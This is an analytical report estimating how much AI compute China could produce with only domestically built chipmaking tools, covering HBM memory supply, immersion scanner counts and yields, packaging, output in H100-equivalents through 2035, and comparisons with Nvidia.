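Epoch AI uses these figures to model Huawei's output. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for more of it. In the model, XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. That comes to 3,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, the same as the capacity of XMC's planned plant.

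The table below reconstructs the conversion. It assumes steady growth between year-end figures and uses Epoch AI's five-month production delay. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM in 2026 implies about 13 working stacks per wafer, which the table applies to all three years.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafer starts per month at year-end | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
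| CXMT wafers that reach finished accelerators that year | 110,000 | 385,000 | 725,000 |
| Working stacks from CXMT | 1.4 million | 5.0 million | 9.4 million |
| Stacks for Huawei, including XMC's | 1.2 million | 4.0 million | 7.1 million |
| Ascend 950DTs, after a fifth fail in packaging | 240,000 | 800,000 | 1.4 million |

Thirteen stacks per wafer is plausible. A wafer has room for about 530 dies of 120 mm², roughly the size of an HBM3 die. At Wang and colleagues' yields, 185 of those dies would work, enough for 23 stacks, and 16 of those stacks would still work after assembly.

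The figures in the later columns are less certain. Epoch AI expects yields to improve, which would raise them. But future Ascend chips will need much more memory than the 950DT, so the same supply of memory would go into fewer chips. Huawei plans 14.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028.

The 2026 figure now looks too high. If CXMT began limited HBM3E production only in November or December, hardly any of those stacks can be built into finished accelerators before 2027. Huawei would have needed 1.2 million stacks of HBM3 or custom memory from wafers started by July. That is hard to reconcile with Downing's report that nobody in China was making HBM in volume.

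### An estimate of 7 million stacks

In February, Grunewald and Akula estimated that Chinese companies could make about 7 million units of HBM in 2026, enough for 600,000 accelerators. They call the units "dies" but must mean stacks, since they allow eight stacks per accelerator and assume 70% of packages work. Epoch AI's model implies only about 1.5 million stacks from CXMT and XMC together, and Patel and colleagues predicted about 2 million.

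Grunewald and Akula don't give the wafer numbers or memory yields behind their estimate, but optimistic assumptions about both could explain it. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's 70% yield, it would get about 37 stacks from each wafer. Its capacity was expected to grow from 5,000 to 30,000 wafers a month during 2026, or about 210,000 wafer starts over the year. Counting all of them as 2026 output gives 7.8 million stacks. Using CXMT's actual yields and allowing for a five-month delay removes most of those stacks from the total.

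Grunewald and Akula's estimate works out to 600,000 accelerators and Epoch AI's to 240,000. This gap is smaller than the gap in stacks because Grunewald and Akula assume eight stacks per chip, while Epoch AI assumes four. Grunewald and Akula call their estimate highly uncertain, and the news since February fits the lower estimates better.

### Chinese memory, imported tools

The forecasts above cover Chinese-made memory, including memory made with foreign tools. Grunewald and Akula report that CXMT relies on stockpiled ASML immersion scanners and on equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. They cite an analysis that found CXMT probably had enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. The forecast growth to 100,000 wafers a month in 2028 may therefore require more imported equipment or Chinese replacements.

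Having to use Chinese suppliers already seems to be slowing CXMT down. TrendForce attributes the delay to CXMT's HBM3 partly to this requirement and partly to technical barriers.

Factory space is unlikely to limit production. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* describes a finished fab at Swaysure, a Shenzhen memory maker, with room for 140,000 wafers a month, and space at JHICC for another 120,000. It cites a forecast that China's total DRAM capacity will reach 1.41 million wafers a month by 2030. But in an all-domestic supply chain, memory fabs would have to share a small supply of scanners with logic fabs.

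### How many scanners would memory need?

CXMT makes most of its DRAM on a process called G4, where the basic feature size F is roughly 16 nm and each cell covers 6F². In the usual layout, the wires that select a row of cells have a pitch of 2F, or 32 nm, and the wires that read the data have a pitch of 3F, or 48 nm. Since immersion DUV can't print a pitch below about 76 nm in one exposure, the row wires need quadruple patterning and the data wires need double patterning.

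CXMT hasn't published the number of immersion exposures, but a rough count is possible:

| Part of the DRAM die | Immersion exposures (estimated) |
|---|---|
| Islands of silicon for the transistors | 3 |
| Row wires | 2 |
| Data wires and their contacts | 4 |
| Capacitors and their contacts | 4 |
| Control circuits around the cells | 7 |
| Total | 20 |

The true number could easily be anywhere from 15 to 30. The through-silicon vias add none, because older scanners can print holes that large.

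If each wafer needs 20 exposures, the slower Chinese scanner assumed earlier could support about 2,200 DRAM wafers a month. CXMT would need 14 of these scanners to make 30,000 HBM wafers a month and 45 to make 100,000. Epoch AI considers it reasonable that CXMT could reach ten times its end-2026 HBM capacity by 2030. That would take about 136 scanners, more than the 107 that China builds by then in the middle production case.

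Memory would need more scanner time than logic. One N+3 wafer takes 50 exposures and supplies about 20 finished 950DTs, or 2.5 exposures each. Allowing for packaging losses, each finished 950DT also needs five HBM stacks. A memory wafer takes 20 exposures and yields 13 stacks, so five stacks take 7.7 exposures. China would therefore have to give memory about three of every four scanners it set aside for the 950DT. If SMIC and CXMT got equal numbers of scanners, SMIC would spend about two-thirds of its scanner time on dies that had no memory to go with them.

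| Overall HBM yield | Exposures for memory per 950DT | Exposures for logic per 950DT | Memory's share of scanner time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7 | 2.5 | 75% |
| 50% | 3.8 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 70% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 52% |

Improving CXMT's yield would therefore help as much as building many more scanners. Doubling it from 25% to 50% would let the same scanners support about 60% more 950DTs.

The first Chinese scanners may also be too inaccurate for G4. An older process would be easier, because if F were 19 nm or more, even the row wires would be at least 38 nm apart and double patterning would be enough. The dies would hold less memory for their size, and the stacks would probably be slower. JHICC already uses mature processes for its HBM2E, and the first all-domestic HBM could well be made the same way.

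### Accelerators without HBM

Huawei's 950PR has no HBM. It has 128 GB of memory, more than the 96 GB in the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026, but only 40% as much bandwidth.

The lower bandwidth matters most when a language model generates text. With 8-bit weights, the chip does two operations per user, a multiplication and an addition, for each byte of weights it reads. The 950PR can do about 625 operations in the time it takes to read one byte (1 PFLOPS divided by 1.6 terabytes per second), so it must serve about 310 users at once to keep its arithmetic units busy. The 950DT needs about 125. Keeping the units busy is harder in real workloads because the chip must also read each user's conversation from memory, and it can't share those reads between users.

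Training depends less on bandwidth, because the chip processes large batches of text and uses each weight many times after reading it. Reinforcement learning is an exception, because the model trains on answers it generates itself, and generating them is much of the work.

Patel and colleagues seem too harsh in dismissing such memory, including for modern reinforcement learning. An H100 has about 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth and does about 590 operations for each byte it reads, almost the same ratio as the 950PR. The 950PR has roughly half the H100's arithmetic speed and bandwidth, but more than its 80 GB of memory. AI companies have trained and run leading models on H100s. With 950PRs, they would need about twice as many chips, which would spend more of their time exchanging data.

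The 950PR has a big advantage for an all-domestic supply chain because its memory needs no vias, thinning for stacks or base dies. If ordinary DRAM gives three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, as Wang and colleagues estimate, the 950PR's 128 GB would take about 3.4 exposures after packaging losses, compared with 7.7 for the 950DT's 96 GB. China could then make about 70% more 950PRs than 950DTs with the same scanners. Epoch AI finds no sign in Huawei's plans through 2029 that the company will use memory like the 950PR's again, but those plans are based on a growing supply of HBM.

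### Memory on top of logic

Huawei also hopes to put memory directly above or below the logic die. HBM sits beside the logic die, so all its data has to cross the die's edge. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edge, which leaves larger chips short of bandwidth. Memory above or below the die can connect across its whole surface.

This needs hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on two pieces of silicon without solder. YMTC already uses it to make flash memory, and Tom's Hardware's *YMTC partners with CXMT for HBM* describes that experience as YMTC's main contribution to a possible partnership with CXMT. But flash memory tolerates defects and stays fairly cool. An accelerator uses hundreds of watts, and DRAM loses its charge faster when hot.

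A single layer of DRAM would also hold too little memory. At the density of a 24-gigabit HBM die of 120 mm², a layer covering both of the 950's compute dies would hold about 20 GB, so matching the 950DT's 96 GB would take five layers. Bonding whole wafers would also pair good dies with bad ones. If 35% of the logic dies and 35% of the memory dies worked, only 12% of the pairs would work, even with perfect bonding. The manufacturer can avoid this by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, but that is slower.

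Huawei doesn't plan to stack logic dies in an Ascend until 2030, so memory on logic is unlikely to relieve the HBM shortage much before then.

### Packaging capacity and yield

The finished stacks and logic dies still have to go onto an interposer. A 950DT has eight of them in total, and a failure with any one can waste the whole package. If each has a 97% chance of success, 78% of packages work, close to the 80% that Epoch AI assumes. Grunewald and Akula assume 70%.

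China's total capacity for packaging accelerators isn't public, but the volumes needed are modest. If an interposer measures 1,500 mm², about 30 fit on a wafer. Making a million finished 950DTs a year would then take around 3,500 interposer wafers a month, assuming a fifth of packages fail. The wires on an interposer are far coarser than those on a logic die, so older scanners can print them, including types that SMEE already sells.

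The Chinese companies JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign companies for decades, and Tongfu worked with CXMT on its first HBM samples. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are also adding capacity to make vias and stack HBM dies, work that the Korean companies do themselves. Packaging could still cause shortages if HBM production grew quickly, but it seems much less likely than memory to limit an all-domestic supply.

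### Bonding, thinning and via tools

The foreign suppliers in the table come mainly from Epoch AI.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese-built tools |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | China is strong in etching generally |
| Filling vias with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | No clear evidence of use in HBM |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | No clear evidence of use in HBM |
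| Stacking dies with solder | Hanmi | Naura, Maxwell and U-Precision are developing HBM assembly tools |
| Hybrid bonding | EV Group, Besi, Applied Materials | Naura unveiled a machine in March 2026 |
| Polishing surfaces for hybrid bonding | Applied Materials | Hwatsing is the leading Chinese maker |
| Inspecting bonds | KLA, Onto, Camtek | Weak, as in other inspection |

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* suggests that the new assembly tools could let China localise HBM production fully within several years. That is plausible for stacking, because solder bumps are tens of micrometres apart and a bonding machine can be off by a micrometre or two, whereas a scanner working on N+3 can be off by only a few nanometres. Speed also matters less. Patel and colleagues note that CXMT can use older, slower bonders in place of Hanmi's restricted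 ones without raising its costs much. Making the DRAM wafers would still require Chinese immersion scanners, which are much harder to build than bonders.

For now, Chinese companies can legally import most bonding machines, and they are buying more of them. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker of hybrid bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

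## How much AI compute does this add up to in a year?

China will probably make no all-domestic AI chips in 2028, then about 60,000 H100e in 2030 and 2 to 3 million H100e in 2035. The 2035 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of five. These estimates count a chip as all-domestic if its logic and memory are both made with Chinese-built scanners, even if the scanners have Japanese parts. China's total output will be much higher for as long as SMIC and CXMT can keep their ASML machines running.

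### 25 scanners on paper

If Aishengna meets its plan, it will have built 25 immersion scanners by the end of 2027. The table below starts with the most generous assumptions about those machines, then adds one realistic condition per row while keeping the earlier ones. All the figures assume that a fifth of packages fail.

| Condition | H100e a year |
|---|---|
| All 25 scanners perform like SMIC's ASML machines and print only Ascend 950 logic | 6 million |
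| They perform like the slower Chinese scanner assumed earlier | 2.7 million |
| They also have to print the HBM | 660,000 |
| Only 40% of their time goes to AI chips | 260,000 |
| The logic comes from a new fab with 0.5 fatal defects per cm² | 190,000 |
| Only a quarter of the scanners can print the finest layers | 48,000 |

In the first two rows, logic is plentiful but memory is scarce, since Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support only about 1 million H100e of Huawei chips in 2028. Patel and colleagues reached the same conclusion about SMIC's existing capacity. But CXMT prints that HBM on ASML scanners. If the same 25 machines have to make both memory and logic, scanner time limits both, and the total falls by three-quarters.

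The last row could lower the estimate just as much. DIGITIMES and most other outlets describe Aishengna's machine as a 28 nm scanner, and nobody has published its overlay. If none of the 25 machines could align N+3's lowest wires, the year's AI compute would be zero, however fast they ran.

### The inputs

The estimates for 2028, 2030 and 2035 use the slow, middle and fast production paths from earlier, extended to 2033 by assuming annual production keeps growing by 4, 10 or 20 scanners a year. A scanner counts towards a year's output only if Aishengna or another Chinese company built it at least two calendar years before. This gap allows time for SMIC to install and test the scanner before starting wafers. For accelerators finished in 2030, SMIC starts the wafers around November 2029 on average.

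AI compute comes to zero in the low and central cases for 2028 and the low case for 2030, because no Chinese scanner is yet printing the finest layers of a 7 nm-class chip in production. The table gives the inputs for the other six cases.

| | 2028 high | 2030 central | 2030 high | 2035 low | 2035 central | 2035 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners in service | 5 | 37 | 65 | 143 | 287 | 565 |
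| Share that can print the finest layers | 40% | 25% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Share of those used for AI chips | 50% | 40% | 50% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Scanners making AI chips | 1 | 3.7 | 16 | 7 | 57 | 170 |
| Exposures per scanner per month | 44,000 | 44,000 | 61,000 | 29,000 | 61,000 | 77,000 |
| Fatal defects per cm² of logic | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| HBM stacks per memory wafer | 13 | 13 | 20 | 13 | 20 | 26 |
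| Packages that work | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| H100e per accelerator | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Every case assumes that a logic wafer needs 50 exposures and a memory wafer needs 20, that each accelerator uses two compute dies and four HBM stacks, and that logic gets 40% of scanner time and memory gets 60%. A mature logic fab would need less than 40%, but a new one throws away so many dies that it needs more.

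The share of scanners that can print the finest layers is the least certain input, and the values are judgements. The central case for 2030 assumes that the first machines will never print layers finer than 28 nm, and that only the best of the later machines will. The share used for AI chips allows for Hua Hong's scanners, which make other products, and for the phone chips and ordinary DRAM that SMIC and CXMT will still want to sell.

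The scanner speeds assumed here are cautious. Tom's Hardware puts ASML's current flagship at 330 wafers an hour, while the central case for 2030 assumes 100 for a Chinese machine that works 60% of the time. ASML's product page, *DUV lithography systems*, reports that its latest immersion scanners have run more than 6,000 wafers in a day. At that rate, a scanner would make about 180,000 exposures a month, more than twice the figure in the 2035 high case. Catching up on speed is likely to take more than small improvements. *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016) reports that when ASML redesigned the NXT:1980Di for the extra exposures that multipatterning needs, its speed rose from 250 to 275 wafers an hour.

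The range of defect figures reflects disagreement about whether SMIC's process suits large chips. The low case is in line with the doubts TechInsights raised in March 2026, and the high case is closer to TechInsights' more optimistic May analysis of smaller dies.

Huawei's plan to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations would add little to the yearly total. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only 20% denser than N+3, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. A chip with four times the silicon takes four times as much scanner time, so the same scanners can make only a quarter as many, and total compute stays about the same. The 2035 high case therefore adds only the 20% gain from higher density.

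### The central case for 2030, line by line

In the central case China has 37 immersion scanners old enough to count. A quarter of them can print the finest layers, and 40% of those make AI chips:

37 × 25% × 40% = 3.7 scanners

At 44,000 exposures a month each, they make 1.95 million exposures a year. Logic gets 40% of these and memory 60%.

| | Logic | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures a year | 780,000 | 1.17 million |
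| Exposures per wafer | 50 | 20 |
| Wafers a year | 15,600 | 58,600 |
| Working parts per wafer | 19.4 dies | 13 stacks |
| Working parts a year | 302,000 dies | 762,000 stacks |
| Parts per accelerator | 2 | 4 |
| Accelerators, after a fifth of packages fail | 121,000 | 152,000 |

The supply of logic dies limits production. SMIC makes enough dies for 121,000 accelerators a year, and after supplying those, CXMT has enough memory left for 31,000 more. At 0.51 H100e each, the 121,000 accelerators add up to about 62,000 H100e.

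Planners who divided the scanners perfectly would get about 70,000. They could get roughly 100,000 by making the 950PR, because its ordinary memory takes less scanner time and they could use the freed scanners for logic. The 950PR would be slower at generating text.

That output needs only 1,300 logic wafers a month. The kind of trial line that Chinese academics and executives have proposed for 2030 might produce that many if it opened a year early and the government reserved it for AI.

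### Results for all the cases

| | Accelerators that logic allows | Accelerators that memory allows | Output in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 low and central | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 high | 33,000 | 41,000 | 17,000 |
| 2030 low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2030 central | 121,000 | 152,000 | 62,000 |
| 2030 high | 1.5 million | 1.4 million | 730,000 |
| 2035 low | 135,000 | 170,000 | 55,000 |
| 2035 central | 7.1 million | 5.0 million | 2.6 million |
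| 2035 high | 35 million | 24 million | 15 million |

Whether logic dies or HBM limits output depends on how mature the fabs are. A new fab loses most of its 400 mm² logic dies to defects, so logic is the limit at first. As defects fall, each logic wafer yields many more working dies, and HBM becomes the limit again, as it is for Huawei now. If scanner time is divided 40 to 60 and CXMT gets 20 HBM stacks from a wafer, the limit shifts from logic to HBM at about 0.33 defects per square centimetre.

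By 2035 the central case needs about 28,000 logic wafers a month, less than half of what SMIC can already start on imported scanners. It also needs 105,000 HBM wafers a month, about as many as analysts expect CXMT to start by the end of 2028 with its present tools. So in this case, a supply chain using only Chinese-built tools in 2035 looks a lot like China's supply chain of the late 2020s.

Packaging doesn't limit output in any of these cases only because they all assume that China builds the packaging lines it needs. In the central case for 2030, 2,000 interposer wafers a month would be ample. The high case for 2035 would need about 85,000 a month, and a packaging shortage is quite possible in that case.

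### Published estimates

None of the main published estimates is for all-domestic chips. The table converts them to H100e where the source gives only a number of chips.

| Estimate | Year | H100e | What may be foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | About 1 million | The tools for logic, memory and packaging |
| Epoch AI, optimistic memory growth | 2030 | 12–18 million | The same |
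| McGuire, median | 2027 | 1.0 million | Dies, memory and tools |
| McGuire, aggressive | 2027 | 2.0 million | The same |
| Patel and colleagues, if memory were unlimited | 2026 | About 4 million | The memory, and the tools for everything |

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, assumed that Huawei would make 2 million Ascend 950s in 2027, or 4 million on aggressive assumptions. McGuire based the lower number on the high end of public estimates, but seems to have misread one of them, reporting that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues counted 805,000 for that year in their September 2025 SemiAnalysis report, and forecast 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026 without foreign HBM. The error makes McGuire's 2025 baseline too low, though the 2027 figures are still close to Epoch AI's.

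Patel and colleagues, who describe logic as ample, calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM to match all of China's leading-edge logic capacity. Nearly all that capacity depends on ASML scanners, so the figure doesn't show what Aishengna's machines could support.

Every all-domestic chip is also a Chinese-made chip, so an estimate of Chinese-made output is an upper bound on all-domestic output in the same year, provided that the estimate is right and covers the same kinds of chip. Epoch AI's estimate of 1 million H100e leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, so all-domestic output could in principle exceed it, but China won't have enough scanners for that in 2028. Making that much compute with the slower Chinese scanners would take about 40 of them, all able to print the finest layers and all devoted to AI. In the middle production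 path, China will have built 17 by the end of 2027.

Epoch AI's figure of 12 to 18 million for 2030 is much rougher. Epoch AI assumes that China will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. It also guesses the specifications of the Ascend 980, which Huawei has not published. Epoch AI calls the result one scenario, not a point estimate.

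A shortage of logic wafers might keep Huawei from reaching that range even with imported tools. At 13 H100e per wafer before packaging losses, making 12 to 18 million H100e would take 98,000 to 147,000 logic wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 a month in 2027, for all its customers. Denser chips, better yields or Huawei's own fabs could close the gap, so the scenario is possible, but it depends on logic supply as well as memory.

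China could not make 15 million H100e in 2030 with only Chinese scanners. Making the logic chips would take 110 to 170 of these slower machines and making China's HBM would take another 270, for a total of around 400, but the middle path produces only 107 by the end of 2030. The high case reaches 15 million H100e in 2035, five years after Epoch AI's scenario reaches it with foreign tools.

Foreign supply can also outweigh all of this. McGuire considered a case in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200 chips in 2026. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as an H100, so those sales would bring in more compute than the central case for all-domestic production in 2035. Epoch AI tested an extreme smuggling case in which Huawei obtained ten times as much foreign HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028. That memory would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output from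 just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million.

### Nvidia's output

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100e, and close to 100 million H100e a year by 2028. The 2026 figure works out to about 63,000 H100e a day, slightly more than an all-domestic Chinese supply chain would make in all of 2030 in the central case. The central case for 2035 equals about six weeks of Nvidia's 2026 production, or less than ten days at the 2028 rate. Only the high case for 2035 is of the same order of magnitude as Nvidia's current output. Nvidia will presumably be making more by then, and Google and other American companies also make AI chips.

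Most of this gap would remain if China kept its foreign tools. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output on Chinese HBM to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, and even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Nvidia is more than 20 times ahead. In 2026 the gap comes mostly from memory. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and pairs 2.7 times as much compute with each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times and the gap in compute per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, for a total of about 100.

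Chinese chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. A 950DT has half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but about 1.2 times its bandwidth, so the 5 million accelerators in the central case for 2035 would have the bandwidth of 6 million H100s. Bandwidth may be the more useful measure for running large language models. Epoch AI projects that Huawei will reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028 when measured by bandwidth, instead of 1%.

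### Which inputs matter most

The central case for 2035 is 2.6 million H100e. The next table shows how that figure changes when one input at a time is set to its low or high value and the others stay the same.

| Input | Range | H100e a year |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners in service | 143–565 | 1.3–5.1 million |
| Share that can print the finest layers | 20–60% | 1.0–3.1 million |
| Exposures per scanner per month | 29,000–77,000 | 1.2–3.2 million |
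| HBM stacks per memory wafer | 13–26 | 1.7–3.3 million |
| Share used for AI chips | 25–50% | 1.6–3.2 million |
| Fatal defects per cm² of logic | 0.50–0.18 | 1.3–2.6 million |
| H100e per accelerator | 0.41–0.61 | 2.1–3.1 million |
| Packages that work | 70–80% | 2.2–2.6 million |

The three inputs that matter most all describe the scanners. In 2030, the most important is the share of scanners that can print the finest layers, because its low value is zero. Doubling the fleet would not increase AI chip output if the new machines are only good enough for 28 nm.

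Better logic yields don't help in this table because memory is already the limit in the central case. They would help if the government could move scanners from SMIC to CXMT as yields improved. Moving scanners is hard because a fab has to dismantle, transport and requalify each one, so in practice the government would direct new scanners to whichever company was short.

The low and high cases for 2035 differ by a factor of about 270 because the low case sets nearly every input to its worst value and the high case sets nearly every input to its best. If the inputs varied independently, so many would rarely go the same way at once, and the range would be roughly 500,000 to 6 million H100e. But they aren't fully independent. For example, how well a Chinese lens worked and how easy it was to make would affect both the number of scanners and the share that could print 7 nm-class chips. The true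 uncertainty is therefore wider than that range, and 2035 output well below 500,000 H100e would not be very surprising.

### LogicFolding

Huawei's main plan for working around SMIC's limits is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit across two or more stacked logic dies. In 2026 Huawei applied it to part of a Kirin phone chip and reported 54% more transistors for the same footprint. By 2031 Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by stacking 5 nm-class dies. The first Ascend chip to use the technique, the 990, is due in 2030, according to Epoch AI.

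The technique raises compute per chip much more than it raises the yearly total. A two-layer chip has twice the logic in the same footprint, but printing both layers takes about twice the scanner time. Shorter wires do help. Huawei reports that the folded Kirin can run at a 13% higher clock speed or use 41% less power at the same performance, but not both. If a folded Ascend also ran 13% faster, the 2035 high case would rise from 15 million H100e to about 17 million.

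Stacking could also lower output, because both dies have to work. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone dies worked, half of the two-die stacks made from them would work, and that at the same defect density, only about 1% of stacks of 800 mm² dies would. Testing the dies before bonding would avoid most of this loss, but only if Huawei can test half a circuit before attaching the other half.

LogicFolding is therefore a weak reason to raise the production estimate, though a better reason to expect more powerful individual chips. Training a large model on more powerful chips requires fewer connections between them.

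### EUV

A Chinese EUV scanner could raise the high case substantially, because one EUV exposure replaces several immersion exposures. AnandTech's *ASML to Ship 30 EUV Scanners in 2019* reports ASML's rule of thumb that a fab needs one EUV scanner per EUV layer for every 45,000 wafers it starts each month. ASML's van den Brink expected nine EUV layers at 7 nm, so a fab starting 45,000 wafers a month would need nine scanners for its finest layers. Printing those layers with immersion would take about 41 of the slower Chinese machines, at N+2's 40 exposures per wafer.

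The bigger benefit of EUV would be to free immersion scanners for memory. If EUV scanners printed all the logic in the 2035 high case, the immersion scanners could all print HBM, and output would rise from 15 million to as much as 25 million H100e. That is an upper limit because an EUV process still uses immersion for some layers. China would need about 24 EUV scanners as fast as ASML's were in 2019. With the 100-watt light source reported from Harbin, it might need several times as many.

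The Shenzhen project aims to make working chips by 2028, but even if it succeeds, China will still be far from having two dozen production machines. The AI Futures Project found that ASML's EUV tools could be called pre-commercial for thirteen years, from 2006 until 2019. For EUV to add much to China's AI compute by 2035, China would have to reach commercial production at least two years earlier than the forecasters' base rate implies, then build scanners quickly.

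### AI-assisted tool development

AI could speed up Chinese toolmakers in ways that aren't reflected in ASML's history. The AI Futures Project points out that lithography machines depend on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help write. It also expects better simulation to replace some physical experiments, automated laboratories to run more of them, and advanced robots to help scale up production.

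AI could improve overlay, which depends heavily on software that predicts and corrects errors in the lens, the stage and the wafer. In the model's 2030 high case, half of the scanners are good enough for the finest layers. If AI-written corrections made all of them good enough, output would double to about 1.5 million H100e. AI could also find the causes of defects sooner, which would raise yields from the same number of wafers.

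It would do less to increase the number of scanners, at least at first, because lenses would still be slow to make. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese chipmakers could want more than 100 lithography machines a year, far more than ASML's customers wanted in the early years of EUV. The fast production path doesn't reach 100 until 2031. If AI and robots removed the bottleneck in optics before then, the high case for 2035 would be far too low. The 2030 figure would change much less, because it depends on machines that China has to build by the end of 2028.

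## How many years would it take to accumulate a frontier-scale cluster?

In the central case, China's all-domestic chips would together match the compute of today's largest AI data centre in mid-2034, about four and a half years after the first one leaves the factory. That assumes every chip goes to the same project. They would reach that level in 2031 in the high case and in 2045 in the low case. By any of those dates, the largest data centre will probably be far bigger than today's, unless a treaty has stopped it from growing.

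### Four sizes of "frontier"

| Target | H100e | Ascend 950s needed |
|---|---|---|
| A large cluster of 2024 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| A half-million-H100e project | 500,000 | 980,000 |
| Colossus 2, as of late 2026 | 1.11 million | 2.2 million |
| A leading developer's whole fleet | 5 million (assumed) | 9.8 million |

The smallest target is 100,000 H100e, the world record in September 2024. Colossus 1, Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis, reached it that month, according to Epoch AI. Its successor, Colossus 2, passed half a million H100e in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) now puts it at 1.112 million H100e, with 946 MW of power for its computing hardware and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. A site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic has since overtaken it in power, at 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).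 But *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) still treats Colossus 2 as the largest by compute.

Estimates of a developer's whole fleet are mostly guesswork. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and shares Colossus 2, and the two sites would have about 2.3 million H100e if New Carlisle got as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 2. Anthropic also has chips elsewhere, so 5 million H100e is a reasonable round number for a leading developer.

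### This year's survivors plus new chips

The stock of working chips at the end of a year is

S(t) = (1 − a) × S(t − 1) + C(t)

where a is the share of chips that fail for good each year and C the year's output in H100e. The table applies this to the central case, with a at 9%. It assumes that the first all-domestic chips appear at the start of 2030 and that output then grows by the same factor every year, from 62,000 H100e in 2030 to 2.6 million in 2035.

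| Year | Survivors from earlier years | New chips | Stock at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | 62,000 | 62,000 |
| 2031 | 56,000 | 131,000 | 187,000 |
| 2032 | 171,000 | 276,000 | 447,000 |
| 2033 | 406,000 | 583,000 | 989,000 |
| 2034 | 900,000 | 1.23 million | 2.13 million |
| 2035 | 1.94 million | 2.60 million | 4.54 million |

China would also have older chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). About 1 million of that is in foreign data centres, leaving 1.8 million inside China. If China added nothing to this stock and lost 9% of it a year, about 900,000 H100e would still work at the end of 2033. So for the first few years, all-domestic chips would add little to what China already had.

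### How long do accelerators last?

The 9% comes from American data centres. SpaceDaily attributes it to a Meta study of its Llama model, and *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) gives the same figure from David Bader, a data scientist, who may have been relying on the same study. It could be too high for this purpose, because many failures are temporary. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on an American research system with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. In one incident, a fault in a control processor took a server out of service for 23 hours, and a reboot fixed it.

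Estimates from older hardware disagree widely, even about the same machine. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of compute wears out each year, based on a study of Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Goedecke examined Titan's survival curves in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* and found that over 95% of the GPUs in the best-cooled position still worked after three years, which implies a loss of less than 2% a year. After six years, the share still working in that position ranged from over 90% to just over 60%, depending on how close the GPUs were to the cold air. Heat evidently explains part of the disagreement. The 2.8-year average may also leave out GPUs that never failed.

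Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia launched in 2020. This is evidence against the popular claim that AI chips last three years at most, which Goedecke traces to an anonymous Google architect quoted by a pseudonymous investor.

Companies replace chips early for financial reasons. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) notes that an old chip becomes worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output can earn. But a government that couldn't get better chips would keep running the old ones, so the physical failure rate is the right one to use here. The first all-domestic chips might fail more often than Nvidia's because their packaging and memory would be new. The 9% rate is a compromise between that risk and the evidence from Titan.

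### When losses cancel output

If output stays constant, the stock eventually stops growing, because failures each year equal the number of new chips. That happens when

S = C / a

| Constant yearly output | Limit at 3% losses | Limit at 9% | Limit at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 H100e (2028 high case) | 570,000 | 190,000 | 57,000 |
| 62,000 H100e (2030 central case) | 2.1 million | 690,000 | 210,000 |
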